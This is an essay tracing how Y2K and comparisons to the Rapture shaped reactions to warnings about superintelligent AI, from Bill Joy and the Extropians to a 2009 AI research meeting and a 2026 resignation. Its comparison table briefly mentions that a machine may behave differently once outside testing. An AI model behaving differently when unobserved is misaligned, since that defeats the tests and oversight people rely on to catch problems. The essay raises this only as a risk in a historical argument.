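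Joy's standing in the industry explains the attention he received better than the millennium does. Markoff stressed that such warnings usually came from social critics or scientists outside the mainstream, whereas Joy had written an early version of the Unix operating system. When an Australian current affairs programme interviewed Joy by satellite that April, Broderick watched with some irritation, because it had declined to interview him about the same ideas when *The Spike* came out three years earlier. The millennium was also approaching in 1997, but it did not help Broderick. The comparison is imperfect, because technology shares peaked in the month Joy's essay appeared, which gave editors a further reason to want a Sun executive on the air.

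The round number probably helped in a smaller way, by giving magazines an occasion to print articles about the distant future. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote one for *Technology Review* on whether the world of 3000 would be as unthinkable to us as ours would have been to people a thousand years ago. He answered, in a passage quoted by Foresight Institute, that the future would not be "unrecognizably exotic" because something human stays constant through every change. His answer assumes that humans will still be in charge, which Joy doubted.

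Joy expected the timing of his warning to hurt its credibility. "After Y2K didn't happen," he told Garreau, "some people will feel free to dismiss this, saying everything will work out." We can compare this prediction with what his critics wrote.

Nathan Myhrvold, on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions "for as long as there has been technology", because change frightens them. He could have made this argument from failed predictions in any decade. Postrel, who didn't mention Y2K, objected to relinquishment on political grounds, since enforcing it would mean inspecting every garage and basement on a planet of six billion people.

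Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, cited Y2K as a danger that society had forestalled by planned, collective action. Brown was chief scientist at Xerox and Duguid a researcher at Berkeley. They thought Joy focused on how fast technology was advancing and overlooked the people who would slow it down. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had promised a nuclear plant in every home while pessimists foresaw nuclear apocalypse. Protesters, regulators and worried neighbours then slowed the industry to a crawl. Brown and Duguid also thought that Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped to prevent the disasters they predicted, though they offered no evidence that anyone grew more food because of Malthus.

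The clearest use of Y2K against the singularity came in October, when Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) reported on a Carnegie Mellon University conference about computers in 2050. The article opened with the "apocalyptic naysayers" who had expected a counting error to end the world, and its subtitle said believers in smart machines had "not lost the faith". Joy had predicted a similar comparison, but the magazine applied it to both optimists and pessimists. Its more serious argument was about AI researchers' record. Herbert Simon, who spoke at the conference, had predicted in 1965 that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

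The same report is evidence that Y2K had not stopped people from discussing the danger. According to the report, the main debate at Carnegie Mellon was whether machines smarter than people would obey us or destroy us. Raj Reddy, who founded the university's Robotics Institute, said that none of the predictions would come true because society would not spend billions of dollars on robots that exceed human abilities. He was wrong about the money, but his argument was economic, and he did not accuse anyone of religious thinking.

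### The Singularity Institute

The founding of the Singularity Institute in July 2000 might also look like inflated concern. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) first planned to start a whole AI industry and develop the software by open-source methods, but he had dropped or doubted both ideas by the time the institute existed. According to *The Extropian Creed*, the institute grew out of discussions on his e-mail list for Singularitarians. It aimed to build a "seed AI", a program of moderate intelligence that could make itself smarter by rewriting its own code.

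Yudkowsky published the plan on New Year's Day, so the calendar may have affected when he acted, but it was not one of his reasons. Inflated fear is also an unlikely explanation for an institute meant to bring about superintelligence sooner. If the millennium had any effect here, it was to inflate hope.

In November 1996, another member of the Extropians' list doubted Yudkowsky's date of 2025 for the singularity and called the timing very uncertain. Yudkowsky replied that the changes might come "before the turn of the century, quite possibly", which was only four years away. If the approach of 2000 had been influencing him, he should have become more excited as it neared, but by March 1999 he thought 2020 was the most realistic date.

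### The cult label

The charge of cultishness predates MacLeod's novel and most of the alarm about Y2K. In March 1995 *The Observer* introduced McClellan's profile as an account of "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". The members planned a cable news programme that would leave out disasters and report newly discovered genes and faster chips, which reminded McClellan of Soviet bulletins on tractor production. He acknowledged that readers might dismiss them as "techno-nuts". He used the millennium only as background and made fun of the group's cheerfulness. Max More even accused environmentalists of deliberately exaggerating doom.

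By the end of 1996 Yudkowsky was treating the label as a publicity problem. He asked the Extropians to help write a form letter introducing the singularity to outsiders. In *Extropian Form Letter*, Yudkowsky (1996) suggested the title "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". He explained that the end of history would grab attention and 2025 would make the matter seem urgent. "If We're Smart Enough" would separate the idea from "tired doomsday memes" (his example was the greenhouse effect) and from religious ideas that appeal to only one faith. Later that day he told another member not to use the word "Extropian" unless necessary, because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon".

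His outline had fifteen points, and he gave his reason for each. The fifth introduced people who expected doom. Their view "could be true", he wrote, and a possible threat would catch the reader's attention. The sixth introduced uploading to calm the reader down, because "we don't want federal bans on nanotech". A later point covered self-copying machines that might consume the planet. He thought this would also attract attention, though less than it once would have, "after all the false alarms".

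Yudkowsky believed in 1996 that earlier alarms had made the public less patient with new warnings, and so had, in a sense, discredited them. But he was thinking of environmental scares, not the year 2000. He also used the danger mainly to attract attention, and planned to reassure anyone it frightened. He intended readers of the letter to come away thinking that the singularity was exciting and probably fine.

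Yudkowsky wrote that the sole aim was to infect most of the human race as soon as possible. Sullivan, who later distinguished the meanings of the singularity for a science-fiction newsgroup, replied that some members found the strong version of the idea "more cultish than general extropianism". He asked how Bangladeshi and African peasants would respond to the package.

Members had also warned that the idea could make people passive, which Yudkowsky had found absurd until he encountered an example. *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (Yudkowsky, 1997) describes a professor who was trying to produce more efficient chickens. After reading "Staring into the Singularity", the professor thought he might retire, since everything he did would soon be obsolete. Yudkowsky asked whether the chickens might bring the singularity closer by feeding more people, and the professor decided to carry on. Yudkowsky admitted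 that Sandberg had been right and asked the list how to present the idea without this effect. In a published exchange with Kurzweil, Max More later raised the same worry about believers who would sit and wait for a technological rapture.

In September 2000, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published *The Extropian Creed*, the most thorough criticism of the Extropians by someone close to them. He wrote that Extropianism works like most religions, and like Marxism, because it gives its members a simple, optimistic picture of the world and a community that shares it. He thought it "quite fortunate" that the group remained on the fringe.

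His reason was that he thought the Extropians worried too little, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the millennium had discredited AI warnings. Goertzel quoted a 1993 interview in which Moravec said that it doesn't matter what people do, because robots will leave them behind "like the second stage of a rocket". He imagined a far future in which cyborg despots sold air at fifty dollars a cubic metre and cited Extropian writings to justify letting people die. He had once argued on the list that compassion was a universal value. Members replied with a little abuse and some refutations in the style of the novelist Ayn Rand, then went back to their other subjects.

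The cult label harmed the Extropians, but in the 1990s critics applied it to the group's hopes, politics and manners. It could only indirectly discredit warnings about superintelligence, among people who had heard of the subject through the Extropians and rejected everything that came from them.

### Whether scientists dismissed the danger as religion

Some computer scientists described the singularity in religious terms. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, Jaron Lanier wrote that the public had finally noticed an "astonishing belief in an eschatological cataclysm in our lifetimes", in which computers become the ultra-intelligent masters of matter and life. Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the end of the world. Lanier said that many of his friends and colleagues held this belief, so its religious sound evidently hadn't led them to reject it.

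The best evidence from the AI profession comes from a February 2009 meeting on the long-term future of the field. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, organised it for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI researchers. Markoff (2009), in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, reported that the group debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control over computer systems. According to Markoff, the meeting was deliberately held at Asilomar in California because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of moving genes between organisms. The biologists had stopped certain experiments, and their meeting led to guidelines that allowed the work to continue.

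Horvitz then made the religious comparison himself, in remarks that Commonweal reprints. He said something new had happened in the past five to eight years. "Technologists are replacing religion," he said, and their ideas resonated in some ways with the Rapture. Counting back from 2009 puts the change between 2001 and 2004. The Extropians had made Rapture jokes before that, so his dating is doubtful for them, but he evidently did not connect the religious tone with the approach of the year 2000.

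The comparison did not make him drop the subject. He thought that ideas with a religious pull had reached a wide public and that his profession ought to examine them. According to a report quoted by Romanowsky (2009), the panel's researchers discounted the chance of intelligence arising spontaneously from the internet, which was one of Vinge's four routes. They took job losses and robots that kill without human control much more seriously. The newspaper reports don't show whether the panel sorted the claims on their merits or found the grander ones embarrassing.

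By then, the religious comparison was common outside the panel. *Rapture of the Nerds*, a reposted press article that seems to date from the same year, says that some Silicon Valley engineers called Kurzweil's ideas a new form of religion. Forbes (2009) referred to the "cargo-cult enthusiasm" around the singularity and reported that many computer scientists remained sceptical. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a science journalist compared Yudkowsky's beliefs with Francis Collins's belief that Jesus rose from the dead, and called both preposterous. Collins was running the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, at the time, so his example does little to show that such beliefs exclude a person from science.

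Comparisons to the Rapture and Y2K didn't drive away all the money. Google was supporting Kurzweil's new Singularity University while engineers nearby called his ideas a religion, and Forbes reported on two hedge fund managers who had flown from London for a weekend summit because they considered the singularity vital to long-term investment. But these people were paying for the hopeful version of the singularity. No funder is known to have refused to support work on the danger because it sounded like the Rapture or Y2K. This is only weak evidence that the comparisons didn't affect such funding, since rejection letters seldom give such a reason and applicants who expect ridicule may never apply.

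### Other explanations for the neglect

Few researchers worked on the dangers of superintelligence in the years after 2000, and the comparison to religion is one of at least four possible explanations.

AI systems were weak enough that researchers could feel safe even without the memory of Y2K. Brown and Duguid judged that computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with the common sense or social skills of a five-year-old, and that robots could not learn in any significant way. Moravec, at Carnegie Mellon, described Xavier, a 1990s robot that could map a building and find its way down a hallway but might get stuck under the hanging leaf of a potted plant. Scientific American suggested that a student could still earn a doctorate with a robot that loaded a dishwasher, and that the examiners might count the broken glasses. These limits were a fairly good reason to work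 on something else that year, though a poor reason to dismiss a danger forty years away.

Scientists who shared these worries also had little they could do about them. When Garreau asked Joy how he would personally stop the progress he feared, Joy stumbled, saying, "We are tool builders. I'm trailing off here." He was asking people to give up whole lines of research, whereas the biologists of 1975 could name the experiments they wanted to pause. Even scientists who agreed with Joy would have had nothing to study, publish or teach. Yudkowsky's first design for a friendly AI did not appear until 2001, and it came from outside any university.

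Most of the people who knew the arguments best favored developing these technologies. In the press release *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, More (2000) said that relinquishing them would be unethical and would not help humanity survive. Yudkowsky was founding an institute to build superintelligent AI. If the Extropians had enjoyed an excellent reputation in 2000, they would have used it to argue for faster development.

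This last explanation limits how much harm the cult label can have done, because the label could discredit only warnings given by the people it was applied to. Vinge, who described the danger in 1993, was a mathematics professor speaking at a NASA symposium, and Joy was a famous engineer. The label could have done serious damage only later in the decade, when Yudkowsky and his institute had turned from speeding up AI to making it safe but were still known as enthusiasts.

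### Y2K as an analogy for AI

People now cite Y2K both as a false alarm and as a danger averted. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker presents the fear that AI will subjugate us as this century's version of the Y2K bug, a false alarm that clever people talked themselves into. Brown and Duguid, and later James Hughes, counted Y2K as a danger that work had averted. Both views have some support, because the fault was real but the predicted collapse didn't happen. But AI differs from Y2K in almost every respect that made Y2K manageable.

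| | Y2K | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The fault | Known, and visible in the code | In dispute, since nobody has built the machine |
| The deadline | 1 January 2000 for most systems | None, and forecasts differ by decades |
| The repair | Agreed, though slow and expensive | No agreed method, and no agreement on what the machine should want |
| Testing | Set the clock forward | A machine may behave differently once it is outside the test |
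| If the repair fails | Usually possible to fix it afterwards | Perhaps no second chance |

Y2K had a fixed deadline, and Hillis wrote in Newsweek (1998) that the promise of an unspecified disaster on a specific date is "a guaranteed attention getter". He wondered why the public had focused on Y2K and not on bioterrorism or the return of swine flu, and thought Y2K had the makings of a great rumour, with convincing detail and cooperative experts. The deadline also forced managers to stop postponing the work. AI warnings have no such deadline to force action, and their critics will never have a de facto end date like 1 January 2000 on which to say that the threat is over.

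Taken as a false alarm, Y2K shows that specialists can exaggerate a danger, but not whether they are exaggerating now. Y2K specialists became less worried as they tested more systems, whereas Samuel Marks of Anthropic says that the people closest to AI are the most alarmed. If the fear of AI resembled the fear of Y2K, it should have eased as people learned more about the technology. People who fear AI may also be more likely to take jobs where they can study it, so this difference doesn't prove that the alarm is justified.

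The Y2K repairs offer little reassurance about AI. A bank that fixed its programs protected itself whether or not its rivals did the same, so self-interest motivated much of the repair. By Marks's account, an AI company that stops alone merely gives the lead to a competitor, so self-interest discourages caution. "Fix on failure" was also a reasonable policy for an office computer in 1999 because people would still be there to fix it, which may not be true after an AI failure.

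### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 brought the danger more public attention than Joy's essay had. Gilman wrote that it had "lit the world on fire" within a week. Many similar resignations had occurred in the previous two years, and he attributed the stronger response to Coxon's credentials and the colleagues who spoke up in support. Joy had similarly gained a hearing because of his standing in the industry.

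Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". That is a round date a few years away, as the turn of the century was for Yudkowsky in 1996. But Yudkowsky was writing when the best robots could get lost in a corridor, while Coxon had been training systems that already do much of programmers' work. The date could still be wrong, and a resignation letter is not enough evidence for it.

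The religious comparison persisted. Kevin Kelly defended it in the same article that reported Coxon's resignation. Gilman calls Kelly the closest thing Silicon Valley has to an in-house theologian. Kelly became religious after an experience in Jerusalem one Easter morning, and he said that paradise would bore him because there would be nothing left to do.

People have compared the singularity to the Rapture for about thirty years, while attention to the danger has grown from very little to a great deal. The comparison stayed much the same, so it can't explain that growth. AI improved over the same period, which fits the view that its earlier weakness was the main reason people neglected the danger, though safety research also grew and may have helped. The comparison could still have kept attention lower throughout than it would otherwise have been. Even in the week Coxon resigned, Gilman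 first responded to the end-of-decade deadline by saying it was time to start buying better wine.
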